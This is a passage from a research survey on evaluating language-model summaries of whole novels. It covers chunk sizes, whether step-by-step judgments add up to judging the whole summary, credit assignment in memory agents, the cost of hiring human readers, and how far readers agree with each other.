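| Tokens per chunk | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 4,000 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 8,000 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
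| 16,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 32,000 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 64,000 | 0.11 | 0.21 | not tested |

All three models did best with medium-sized chunks, but they date from 2024, and the best size for a newer model may be larger. Missing context is only part of the reason small chunks scored low, because at 1,000 tokens the second model also had to merge about 128 summaries at once.

Questions about characters were hard at every chunk size. In another task, the models had to name a speaker whose name the researchers had hidden in a script, and none of the three got above 18%. Llama's accuracy rose from 4% with the smallest chunks to 17% with the largest, while the other two models changed less. This fits the labelers' complaints, since identifying a character often takes evidence from several scenes.

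Letting neighboring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens did not reliably help. Llama's summary score rose from 0.24 to 0.25 with 16,000-token chunks, but fell from 0.23 to 0.19 with 4,000-token chunks.

Kim and Kim got a different result with their multi-stage system. On two collections of film scripts, chunks of only 300 words gave the best BERTScores, 62.8 and 65.4, compared with about 55 for chunks of 100,000 tokens. On a collection of television episodes with very short reference summaries, the largest chunks scored best. Chunk size may therefore affect the score partly by changing the summary's length.

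Larger chunks also mean fewer levels. With 8,000-token chunks, a 120,000-token book needs only 15 leaf summaries and one merge. A fact with a 90% chance of being kept at each step would then reach the final summary 81% of the time, although its chance at the first step is probably lower when one summary has to cover 8,000 tokens. Checking each leaf summary would also take longer. Labelers took two and a half minutes to read a 600-token passage, and at that pace an 8,000-token passage would take over half an hour.

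Where a book is divided may matter as well as how long the sections are. In *Storyline Trees*, Ou and Lapata (2026) have a language model divide each chapter into scenes, because fixed-length chunks can separate closely related events. Scenes worked better than chapters or generic chunks, but the test was answering questions about novels, and the system took its evidence from the original text of the scenes.

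### Going back to the book while merging

Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers and the model consult the original text when the summaries were contradictory or confusing. They thought this might reduce the build-up of errors, but the model's context window was too small, and the change would have made the labelers' work harder.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested a version of this idea without human labelers. Their test set included 194 books published after 2022, averaging 133,000 tokens. They selected source text by extracting key sentences with a separate program, retrieving passages that matched each summary, or having the model cite passages as it wrote. The model then merged either the summaries with this text or the text alone.

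The table gives the results on books for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models. The first score, PRISMA, breaks the generated summary and a human-written one into single facts and measures how well they match. The second, AlignScore, measures how well the generated summary agrees with the book's text.

| Input to each merge | Match with human summary (PRISMA) | Agreement with book (AlignScore) |
|---|---|---|
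| Summaries only | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| Extracted sentences only | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Retrieved passages only | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| Cited passages only | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Adding extracted sentences to the summaries helped modestly, while dropping the summaries nearly halved the match with the human version. AlignScore is higher for the source-only methods because their summaries stay close to the book's text, even when they include small talk and scenery. Giving the smaller model four times as much room for retrieved passages raised its PRISMA score from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the 38.4 it reached with both summaries and passages. A summary can cover several pages of the novel in one sentence, which leaves room for more of the plot.

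A hand check of one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*, gave results in the same direction. The share of correct claims was 59.1% with summaries only, 72.7% with extracted sentences added, and 48.8% with extracted sentences alone. This is weak evidence, because the first two percentages would fit summaries of just 22 claims each, which would make the improvement three claims.

This method is better suited to correcting errors than to recovering omissions. At each higher level, the system chooses source text only from the passages it kept at the level below, so it cannot recover a scene in a later merge if it left that scene out at the first level.

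## Whether judging each step adds up to judging the whole summary

Passages from the book could help both the model writing a merge and the person judging it. In the 2021 project, however, labelers judged each step only on its own, and no reward passed from one node to another. This works only if steps that each look good on their own produce a good summary of the book.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred a labeler at any node to judge the summary against all the pages of the book beneath that node, using the lower-level summaries, written by a "helper model", only as an aid. A helper that could also answer questions about the text would be even more useful. At the top of the tree, the labeler would then judge the final summary against the whole book, whereas with local judgments the reward there covers only the last merge.

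They decided against this partly because it would have complicated their software. Small context windows were another obstacle, since removed, but the extra work for labelers is still a problem. A height-1 summary covers 10 to 13 leaf passages, which would take about half an hour to read at the labelers' usual pace. A whole set of three comparisons took them only 10 to 15 minutes.

### Faithfulness mostly carries over

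For faithfulness, there is a good argument that local judgments are enough. Suppose that every statement in the leaf summaries follows from the book, and that every statement higher up follows from the summaries one level down. Writing A ⊨ B for "if A is true, B must be true", this gives:

book ⊨ leaf summaries ⊨ height 1 ⊨ height 2 ⊨ final summary

Entailment is transitive, so if the input at each step entails its summary, the book entails the final summary, and nobody has to read the whole book to establish this. Any false statement in the final summary must therefore have entered at a particular step, where a person comparing the summary with its input could have found it.

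Metropolitansky and Larson used their tracing method to estimate where false statements entered their book summaries. Of the false statements the method correctly identified, about 20% came from the leaf summaries, 47% from intermediate merges, and 32% from the final merge. These figures are rough because each version of the method identified only about 24 such statements on average. But they suggest that most errors arose in merges, where checking means reading a few summaries rather than the novel.

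Checking a claim step by step also worked better than giving a model the whole book along with the claim:

| How the model checked each claim | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Down the tree, step by step (GPT-4o) | 70.8% | 96.4% |
| Against passages retrieved from the book (GPT-4o) | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| Against the whole book (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 31.2% | 90.3% |
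| Against the whole book (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 17.7% | 98.7% |

The models in the last two rows differ from the one in the first two, so the gap may be partly due to the model as well as the method. All of these models are out of date. In the step-by-step check, labelers saw the book's own text only at the leaves, the lowest level of the decomposition.

The argument depends on strict entailment, but people summarizing a story accept whatever a careful reader would naturally infer, and more text can overturn such an inference. Wu and colleagues found an example in *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks the main character for "their hand", and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. The model had only the passage and its earlier summaries, and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage".

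A labeler with the same limited context could reasonably have accepted that summary. At the next level, a labeler following the guidelines should prefer a summary that keeps the proposal, since a proposal matters more than a dance. Two reasonable local judgments would then leave a false event in the summary. This kind of mistake is easy to make with novels, because a narrator may be lying, or a character reported dead may return ten chapters later.

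The guidelines partly addressed this problem by letting writers mark a doubtful reading in square brackets, for example with "[maybe]". A summary that did so here would have been faithful to both the passage and the book. But this only works if the writer notices the doubt and later merges preserve it.

In one part of the project, labelers usually worked through the first leaves of a book in one sitting, so they remembered pages that the model had seen only in summary. That could have helped them spot the dance. But Wu and colleagues came to see this as a mistake, partly because the labelers and the model were no longer doing the same task.

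Coherence should be even easier to judge. It doesn't require the passage, so a labeler at the top node can judge it about as well as someone who has read the book. Yet the final summaries often read like lists of events, so the limits on what labelers saw can't fully explain the summaries' faults. Wu and colleagues thought more reinforcement learning on the top-level task could in theory make the summaries more coherent, but they found training at the higher levels difficult.

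### Coverage depends on the rest of the book

Local judgments could ensure coverage too if a fact's importance didn't depend on context. To find the ten most important facts in a book, one could take the top ten from each passage, then the top ten from each group of passages, and so on. No fact in the book's top ten could drop out along the way, because at most nine facts in the book outrank it. Each summary would need room for only ten facts.

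In a novel, however, the importance of a fact depends on other facts, some of which come hundreds of pages later. A clue in a mystery, for example, is a small detail when it first appears, and the guidelines told labelers to penalize small details included for no good reason. A labeler who follows them correctly teaches the model to leave the clue out. This may do limited damage in a conventional mystery, because the detective explains the clues again at the end and the model has a second chance to include them, but it has no second chance when a novel relies on the reader to remember them.

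Feelings that build up through many small details, like the resentment in Wu and colleagues' example, are harder to handle than the clue. With the clue, someone who knew the ending could point to the leaf summary that needed changing, but with the resentment, no single leaf summary is wrong. Adding one cold glance to a summary would not reveal the resentment, and including them all would leave too little room for the plot.

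Letting labelers consult the book would probably correct the misread proposal, because a labeler who checked the chapter would find the dance. It would help less with slow-building feelings such as the resentment. The summaries make sense without it, so a labeler who consults the book only when a summary is confusing would have no reason to look. To notice that it was missing, the labeler would have to read most of the book.

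The same difficulty arises when checking true statements. Metropolitansky and Larson's method wrongly rejected the claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women. It found the three stories but not enough evidence of a connection, because the links are subtle and spread throughout the book. The argument for faithfulness therefore does not cover claims about themes, at least in practice.

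Another possible remedy is to let the model decide how to divide the task, so that it could ask how two characters' relationship changes instead of summarizing fixed chunks in order. Wu and colleagues thought this might ease some difficulties but might not solve the problem of scattered details. Something would still have to prompt the model to ask the right question.

### Ranking models by local judgments

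Local ratings can be too high for every summary as long as they rank the better one first, because the reward model learns only from differences between summaries. Several results from the project are relevant to whether the ratings ranked summaries correctly.

In the best-known result, models trained only on the first subtree, with its single merge, did about as well on whole books as those trained on the full tree. In automatic scoring on BookSum, the larger first-subtree model was slightly ahead of its full-tree counterpart on ROUGE-L (17.1 against 16.9) and slightly behind on BERTScore (0.178 against 0.182).

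Training on low-level judgments worked about as well as training on judgments from the whole tree, though neither produced summaries that matched human ones. One explanation is that merging is much the same skill at every level, so a model that learns it near the bottom can use it near the top. Another is that judgments from the higher nodes were too noisy for the model to learn much from them. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

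The last full-tree model is better evidence that ratings of single nodes can predict which of two models will write worse book summaries. Those ratings had already convinced the researchers that it was worse than its predecessor, and they included it in the final test only for completeness. Readers of the whole books then gave it lower ratings too.

The researchers also report that, for the imitation models, the levels of randomness that worked best on leaf tasks also worked best on whole books. For the smaller model, a setting of 0.6 was best on both. For the larger model, 0.3 was best on leaf tasks, but all three settings did about equally well on whole books, so the match is clear only for the smaller model.

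Ratings at different levels of the tree can also rank models differently. The best full-tree model did worse than the best first-subtree model on low-level tasks and better on high-level ones, and the two did about equally well on whole books. Anyone choosing between them from local ratings would have had to decide how much weight to give each level. Full-tree reinforcement learning implicitly weighted the levels too, since only about a third of its tasks were leaf tasks, although leaf tasks make up around nine-tenths of a typical tree.

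Local judgments are also less reliable when the input is incoherent, because labelers agree less. More labels can average out random disagreement, but they can't resolve a contradiction between two input summaries when nothing in the input shows which is right. Access to the book would help most in those cases.

The models in all these comparisons came from the same kind of training on local judgments, so none had learned to do things that such judgments overlook. A stronger test would include a model that keeps odd details because they matter later, and so gets lower ratings at the leaves but higher ratings for the whole book. The 2021 evidence supports using local judgments to rank similar models, but it doesn't show whether they would rank such a model correctly.

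### Rating novels chapter by chapter

*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compares local and whole-book scores more directly, though it scores novels rather than summaries. The researchers had language models score 150 recent novels, then compared those scores with the books' average reader ratings on Goodreads. In one method, the model scored each chapter, given a summary of the earlier ones, and the researchers averaged the results. In another, it scored a description of the whole book, made up of a plot summary, a character analysis and some excerpts. In a third, it revised its score after every chapter, and in a fourth, it read the entire book and scored it once.

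The table uses Kendall's tau to compare the order of each method's overall scores with the order of the readers' ratings. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of chapter scores | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| Score based on a summary | 0.134 | 0.144 |
| Score revised after each chapter | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| One score for the full text | 0.055 | 0.048 |

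If no two books have the same score, a tau of 0.152 means that the method puts a random pair of books in the right order 57.6% of the time. GPT-4o reading the full text does so 52.8% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Averaging local scores therefore beat these models' whole-book judgment mainly because that judgment was so poor. The full-text test also used only the books short enough for the models' context windows.

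Yang and Jin trained a smaller model on readers' reviews and ratings of other novels. Using the same kind of summary, it reached 0.277, or 63.9% of pairs. Learning from judgments of whole books helped more than any way of dividing the reading. But readers' ratings of a novel depend heavily on taste, and judging a summary is a narrower task.

### Rewarding each step for the final result

An alternative to judging each step separately is to reward every step according to the outcome of the whole task. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *MemAgent* with a model that answers questions about long documents. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps notes of at most 1,024 tokens, which it rewrites after each chunk. At the end, it answers from the notes alone.

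During training, the model makes several attempts at each question. A correct answer earns a reward R of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Every step in attempt i, including the earliest notes, then receives the same credit:

credit = R_i − average R over all attempts

If two attempts in eight succeed, every step in those two receives +0.75, and every step in the other six receives −0.25. A note that preserves an early clue can therefore get credit for a correct answer that comes much later, which was impossible in the 2021 tree.

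The larger of the two trained models answered 80.5% of questions correctly with documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1% with documents of 3.5 million. On questions about books and film scripts from NarrativeQA, the improvement over the underlying model was smaller, from 20% to 25%. Training also carried over modestly to summarization, raising the average ROUGE score for summaries of government reports from 19.0 to 21.8.

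This method avoids much of the coverage problem, because the model knows the question before it starts reading. If the question is about the murderer's alibi, the model can look for it from the first page. A model summarizing a novel has to work out what will matter. A reader also has to judge its summary, whereas a simple program can check a short answer. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) tries to help with late clues by letting the model retrieve its earlier notes when a later chunk makes a detail relevant. This only works if the notes recorded the detail.

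A reward for the final result doesn't show which steps deserve the credit. *InfoMem* (2026) points out that two attempts with correct answers earn the same reward even if one left much better notes. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) observes that a correct answer can also reflect better use of poor notes. Its training method scores what the notes retain from each chunk and credits a correct answer to the notes that supplied the evidence.

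Several recent methods have returned to judging single steps, but by a different test from the one the labelers used. *SUMONE* (2026) rewards a summary if another model can rebuild the source text from it, and penalizes length. This favors keeping information of any kind, so it does little to distinguish a turning point from small talk. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) starts from bounds on how much losing information at each step can harm the final result, and uses them to justify rewarding a summary for how well it predicts later information that matters to the task.

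Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, also look forward, in their case to what the model writes next. They work with models that reason at length about mathematics problems and puzzles. Every few thousand tokens, a second model summarizes the reasoning so far, and the first model continues from the summary. To score a summary, they take continuations that the first model wrote with the full text in view and measure how much less likely it finds the same words with only the summary:

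difference = log p(next words | summary) − log p(next words | full text)

The closer this measure is to zero, the less the summary has left out that matters for what comes next. The method was trained only on stretches of about 4,000 tokens, without using the final answers. When the reasoning ran to 128,000 tokens, it beat uninterrupted reasoning by 10 percentage points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. This is the best evidence here that judging short steps can improve performance on a much longer task.

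Labelers in the 2021 project judged a summary only against its input. A labeler could instead ask whether someone who had read only the summary could follow the next chapter, which would favor keeping names and unresolved questions. But a forward-looking test can also fail to look far enough ahead. Cao and Xie had to reweight their score because it favored copying the last few lines, which help predict the next few words. The reweighted score would still miss a clue that matters 300 pages later.

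## What it costs to get judgments from people who have read the book

Judgments from people who have read the whole book avoid the limits of local judgments, but they take a long time to get. In the 2021 project, labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to write a summary. According to Wu and colleagues, the two together took over 50 times as long as a single task in the summarization tree.

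The time it takes to summarize a whole book is the main practical argument for training on single nodes. In the time labelers spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 books. At 13 hours per book, that is 26,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person.

Even 2,000 books is a generous estimate, because a factor of 50 implies a task of about 15 minutes, which is long for a leaf task. Thirteen hours would cover 120 leaf demonstrations at 6.5 minutes each, or over 400 leaf comparisons at 1.8 minutes each.

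The final test on 40 books still needed whole-book judgments. Reading a book took at least 12 hours on average and writing a summary took at least one, so the 80 readings and 80 summaries took at least 1,040 hours, plus the time for rating. The labelers could have supplied over 4,000 more training labels in those hours, at 15 minutes a task.

Because reading a book takes a long time, it makes sense to ask each reader for many judgments. For Barack Obama's memoir, the larger model alone supplied 15 summaries for readers to rate, six from versions trained with reinforcement learning and nine from versions trained by imitation. Asking one reader to write several summaries of the same book worked less well, because Wu and colleagues found it difficult to get distinct ones.

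### Hiring people who have already read the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, recruited people who had already read a recent book for pleasure, so they paid only for checking AI-written summaries of it and not for the reading. They found 14 such readers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and covered 26 books. For each book, a reader received $200 to check five summaries, each by a different model, one claim at a time. This took about 11 hours on average, with a standard deviation of over six hours.

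Judgments for the 26 books cost $5,200 in total, or $40 for each of the 130 summaries. The summaries contained 3,158 claims, so each claim cost about $1.65 and took a reader about five and a half minutes.

Skipping the reading saved less than one might expect. Suppose that a book takes R hours to read, that a reader judges n summaries of it, and that judging one summary takes J hours. Then:

hours per summary = R / n + J

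In this project J was about 2.2 hours, since five summaries took 11 hours. If the readers had also needed 12 hours to read the book, each summary would have taken an average of 4.6 hours, so hiring people who already knew the book roughly halved the work. With only one summary per book, it would have cut the work from 14.2 hours to 2.2.

Asking for more judgments per reading makes each one cheaper, but it doesn't add books to the test. Five ratings of one novel by the same person all depend on that person's taste and on how hard the novel is to summarize. Wu and colleagues therefore averaged the ratings for each book before estimating the uncertainty across books. Past a certain point, researchers learn very little about how the model does on novels in general from another summary of the same book.

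Kim and colleagues paid about $18 an hour. At that rate, the 1,040 hours behind the 40-book test would cost about $19,000. They consider even $40 a summary too expensive for routine use while developing a model. At that price, the 100,000 judgments needed to match the number of labels in the 2021 project would cost $4 million. Most of that money would pay for checking individual claims carefully, so an overall rating from someone who knows the book should be much cheaper.

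Readers can also write test material instead of judging summaries. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, asked people to write a true statement about a novel they had read and a false one about the same event or character. Models were then given the whole book and had to label both statements correctly. Readers could usually write six to ten pairs an hour and were paid $3 to $5 per pair. The 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, including later checks, which was less than the roughly $8,000 spent on running the commercial models.

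### Finding readers and trusting their memory

Both projects relied on people to report truthfully which books they had read. Readers had to explain their answers, which gives some protection against false reports. Karpinska and colleagues also hired second readers for six of their 67 books, and these readers agreed with 148 of the 152 labels they checked. Such agreement would be unlikely if many of the original readers had lied about reading the books.

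Finding a second reader for a new book is hard. Kim and colleagues found one for only two of their 26 books, at $200 to $250 a book. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the reading. Ou and Lapata checked only one novel by hand because hiring several people to read more books would have cost too much.

For *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2025) recruited mostly students of English literature to write questions about novels they had already read. Many had taken the same courses, so the researchers could easily find a second person who knew a given book. That person needed at most two to three hours to answer the questions about one novel.

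The students received $1.11 to $1.39 a question, and the whole set cost around $3,500. The researchers kept 79.4% of the questions, so each of the 2,305 they kept cost about $1.52. This price would be hard to match elsewhere because the students' pay works out at $5.56 to $8.34 an hour, which is at least double the local minimum wage of $2.78 but far below what the freelancers earned.

Novels that many students have read are also widely discussed online, so their plots may already be in a model's training data. Researchers therefore have to choose between books with many potential readers and books whose plots aren't in that data. A bestseller a few weeks after publication is probably the best compromise, but discussion of it will soon enter training data too.

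Someone who read a novel for pleasure may have finished it months before judging a summary of it. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, argue that readers relying on memory can verify a summary only at a surface level. This criticism seems too strong for the readers in *FABLES*, who had the searchable full text beside the claims. They supplied quotations for 3,051 of the 3,158 claims, and finding these may have taken much of the 11 hours.

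A search box lets readers look up a character the summary mentions, but it is less useful for noticing omissions, because readers have to remember a missing character before they can search for them. Fading memory is therefore probably a bigger problem for judging coverage than for judging faithfulness.

Readers may also ask an AI model instead of looking in the book. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), graders judged answers to questions about books. They worked alone, with the text at hand and no AI tools, and were told to treat the book as the only evidence. Such rules are harder to enforce with freelancers working at home.

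### Whose taste decides the sample

When readers propose the books, what the test covers depends on their taste. Of the 26 books in *FABLES*, 12 are wholly or partly romance, another eight are thrillers or mysteries, and 24 are by women. One was published in 2020 and another in 2022, although the researchers had asked for books from 2023 or 2024.

All of this limits how far the average applies to other books, though it doesn't make the individual judgments less accurate. Karpinska and colleagues found that commercial models labeled 56.4% of pairs correctly for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, such as fantasy. Other differences between the books may explain part of this gap, but the same model could still score considerably lower on a sample with more fantasy.

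Wu and colleagues avoided this by assigning books from the Goodreads list. Their sample is still biased toward the taste of Goodreads users, but they chose it before they knew who would do the reading. Assigning books also meant paying labelers for every hour of reading, including time spent on books they might never have picked up themselves.

### Copyright

Recent novels are under copyright, so someone has to buy them. Wu and colleagues reimbursed their labelers for the books, and Kim and colleagues bought electronic copies. The 26 e-books cost little compared with the $5,200 in wages, and the restrictions on sharing the text matter more than the price.

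Kim and colleagues published their summaries and the readers' annotations but not the novels, so anyone who wants to recheck a disputed claim has to buy the book. Karpinska and colleagues also withheld their statements about the new novels, partly to stop developers from training models on them, and published only a smaller set about classic novels that are out of copyright. Wang and colleagues released the text of 65 of the 89 novels in *NovelQA*, those in the public domain. They kept the test answers private and set up an online system to score other people's results.

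Withholding the material keeps a test usable for longer, but outsiders have to trust the researchers' account of the judgments. Copyright can also interfere with the test. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, two Gemini models did not answer in about 48% of cases, probably because the prompts contained copyrighted books. Partly for this reason, the paper could compare all the commercial models on only 354 of the 1,001 pairs.

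The expense also recurs. A book from 2024 is no longer new to a model trained in 2026, so a test that depends on unfamiliar books needs new books and new readers every year or two. Karpinska and colleagues planned for this and had already begun adding novels when they published their results.

### Study guides and plot summaries

Study guides such as SparkNotes cost researchers almost nothing because someone else has already paid a person to read the book, but there are too few of them to replace a large set of labels. Wu and colleagues point out that existing collections cover only hundreds of well-known books. Their example, by Bamman and Smith, has 439 book-summary pairs. Wikipedia plot summaries are also biased towards well-known works, and models have often seen both kinds of text in training.

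Someone also has to compare the guide with the summary being judged. If the summary includes a detail that the guide leaves out, a person who has read only the guide can't tell whether the detail is false or just minor. Guides are therefore more useful for checking whether a summary covers the main plot than for checking everything it says.

### Asking the author

Authors can judge summaries of their own stories without rereading them. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine experienced writers to submit short stories they had never published online, then rate three AI-written summaries of each. The rating took the writers about 5 to 10 minutes per story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries.

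Using unpublished stories also solves the problem of new books becoming old, as long as the stories stay private. The researchers stored them on password-protected computers and promised to delete them after the study. They also had to warn the writers that the AI companies might keep the text for 30 to 90 days, though the companies said they would not train on it.

The judgments still weren't cheap, even though they took less time. Writers received $50 for each story and its ratings, or $1,250 for 25 stories. Seven of them also marked individual errors in the summaries, which cost another $1,150. That comes to $32 a summary, not much less than the $40 Kim and colleagues paid, although the stories were far shorter. The longest had under 10,000 tokens, while the average novel in *FABLES* had 121,000. Much of the $50 presumably paid for access to the story, since the rating took only minutes.

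| Project | Texts | Who did the work | Total paid to people | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 26 books | Readers who already knew the book | $5,200 | $40 a summary, or $1.65 a claim |
| Karpinska and colleagues | 67 books | Readers who already knew the book | $3,330 | $1.66 a statement |
| Wang and colleagues | 89 novels | Mostly literature students | about $3,500 | $1.52 a question |
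| Subbiah and colleagues | 25 short stories | The stories' authors | $2,400 | $32 a summary |

The items in the last column are not equivalent, since writing a question is different work from checking a claim. But each item cost about $1.50 to $1.70 in all three projects on novels, which saved money by using people who had already read the book.

Authors would be hard to recruit in large numbers. Subbiah and colleagues note that few writers have many good, finished, unpublished stories, and fewer still want to send them to AI companies. Novels would be harder to get, because an unpublished novel may have taken years to write.

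An author's judgment also differs slightly from a reader's. One rating question was whether the summary captured the themes the author had hoped to communicate. An author may know what a scene was supposed to mean even if few readers would get it from the text. Authors are excellent judges of plain facts, but they may be too demanding on interpretation.

### Paying people to read less

Two recent benchmarks save money by having people read short sections instead of whole books. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect false statements in summaries of novels, names the cost of human annotation as a main obstacle. Its 16 annotators worked on sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens from 29 Chinese novels. One person summarized each section and two others corrected the summary. For part of the test, AI models then planted errors in the human-written summaries, so the researchers knew what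 the errors were without asking a reader. Two people checked 204 of the summaries against the source text.

Planted errors give cheap ground truth for faithfulness but not for coverage. The eight kinds of error in *LongNovel* include wrong names, wrong causes and invented events, but not the omission of something important.

Deng and colleagues test for omissions, using 16 recent novels. An AI model lists the key facts in each 4,000-token section of a book and writes questions about them. Another model answers each question from the full book, and an automatic grader compares the answer with the list. People only have to check samples of this work against single sections. At the 2021 labelers' pace, reading one section would take about 17 minutes. The researchers report costs up to 25 times lower than those of another automatic grader, but they don't compare costs with those of using people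 who had read the novels.

The approach has the same weakness as local judgments in a summarization tree, because the model lists the important facts based on one section at a time. The grader won't penalize an answer for omitting a fact that isn't on that list.

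## How far readers agree when they rate a whole-book summary

A reader's rating can serve as ground truth only if it depends mainly on the summary rather than the reader. Researchers usually check this by having two people who know the book rate the same summaries and counting how often they agree. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right, but when they disagree, at least one may be wrong.

### What readers rate

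In the 40-book test, Wu and colleagues asked readers to score each summary from 1 to 7 overall, and again for accuracy, coverage, coherence (whether it makes sense by itself) and abstraction (whether it describes larger arcs instead of listing events). The overall score was a separate judgment, not an average of the four, and readers decided for themselves how much abstraction should count.

As in training, readers judged each summary by how well it used its length, so a shorter one could be rated higher even if it covered less of the plot. Length had little effect on the ratings of book summaries. But the rule is hard to apply, because readers have to imagine how good a summary of each length could have been.

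The table gives the scores for the five sample summaries by the larger model with reinforcement learning:

| Book | Overall | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| *Big Summer* | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
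| *Dear Edward* | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

In four of the five cases, the overall score equals the coverage score. Abstraction seems to have had little effect on the overall score. The best human summary of *In an Instant* got 3.0 for abstraction but 6.3 overall, while the model's summary got 4.5 for abstraction and 2.0 overall.

These averages also show some disagreement. Two readers rated each model summary, so an average ending in .5 means they gave different scores. The samples include five more summaries by the model trained only by imitation, which makes 50 averages in all. The researchers selected five of these to be whole numbers. Of the other 45, 20 end in .5, so the readers differed at least 44% of the time. Six of the ten abstraction averages end in .5, compared with two of the ten for coverage. Most of these differences may have been a single point, which would not necessarily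 change which summary a reader prefers.

### What 80% agreement means

The nearly 80% agreement that Wu and colleagues report concerns which model summary was better. Leaving ties aside, guessing would give 50%.

Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, that each reader picks it with probability p, and that the readers make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

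agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate readers agree 80% of the time, each would be right about 89% of the time. Their average accuracy would change little if one were better than the other. For example, if one were always right, the other would be right 80% of the time, and their average would be 90%.

Agreement between two readers can overstate their accuracy if they make the same mistakes. Two people who have just read a long novel may have forgotten the same subplot, and a well-written summary can mislead them both. If they make the same mistake on 10% of pairs of summaries and err independently on the rest, 80% agreement would mean that each is right only about 79% of the time.

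The 80% agreement rate also combines easy and hard comparisons. The *Dear Edward* summary that kept repeating one sentence was easy to rank, since any reader would have put it last. If half of all pairs were so easy that readers always agreed, they would have agreed on only 60% of the other half, where each reader would be right about 72% of the time. Comparing two similar models mostly involves hard pairs. Averaging over enough books cancels out random mistakes but not mistakes that readers share.

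Both readers had also written their own summary of the book before they rated any others. This probably made them better judges, because they had already decided what mattered in the book. But each may also have favored summaries that resembled their own, which would lower agreement where the two had made different choices. Both were trained labelers who had worked with the same guidelines and received detailed feedback, so people hired only because they have read a book might agree less often.

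### Correcting for chance

Kim and colleagues measured agreement on individual claims. For two of their 26 books, they found a second reader, who labeled 115 claims that the first reader had also labeled. The two readers gave the same label to 105 of them (91.3%).

That sounds much better than 80%, but most claims in the summaries were true. Two people who call nearly everything faithful will agree most of the time, even if they never open the book. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

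κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if they assigned labels to claims at random, with each person using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62, which implies a chance agreement of about 77%. Two people would agree about that often if each labeled a random 87% of claims as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. Chance would produce about 26 disagreements on 115 claims, while the readers disagreed on ten.

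For comparisons of model summaries, where chance agreement is 50%, the same formula gives a kappa of 0.6 for 80% agreement. This is about the same as the kappa for claims, although raw agreement about claims is 11 points higher. The raw percentages are therefore a poor reason to think that readers agree more about claims. Kappas from tasks with such different mixes of answers are only roughly comparable, so the similar values don't show that the tasks are equally hard.

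The sample is also small. Even if the 115 claims were independent, a kappa of 0.62 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.8. Claims about the same book are not independent, and two books are too few to show how much agreement varies between novels.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether each reader labeled equivalent claims consistently. Each reader had checked five summaries of the same book, so the first and the last often made the same point in different words. For example, two summaries of the novel *Wildfire* both said that Aurora suffers from her father's lack of interest in her. For five books chosen at random, 46 of the 127 claims in the first summaries had an equivalent in the last summary, and the reader had given both versions the same label every time.

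This is good evidence that readers didn't assign labels carelessly. With no inconsistencies in 46 cases, the true rate is probably below about 6%. However, a point that appears in two models' summaries is likely to be central to the plot, and so easier to judge than most. Readers may also have remembered their first answer, and someone who has misunderstood a scene can give the same wrong label every time.

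### Scoring a whole summary or its parts

Readers probably agree less on an overall score than on a claim, because they have to decide how much each mistake and omission matters, and they can't settle that by checking the book. They also use the scale differently. A generous reader may give a 5 where a strict one gives a 4, even though both noticed the same faults. This difference lowers agreement on scores but not on which of two summaries is better, so the 80% figure doesn't reflect it.

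*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of splitting a summary into parts. It first surveyed 162 papers that evaluated summarization on collections with long summaries. Only 44 had people judge long summaries, and only 12 of those reported how well the judges agreed.

For their own comparison, they used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. In one method, three people each gave the whole summary a single score for faithfulness. In the other, three people judged each clause as faithful or not, and a summary's score was the share of clauses judged faithful. The table shows how far the three scores for the same summary typically differed, measured as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

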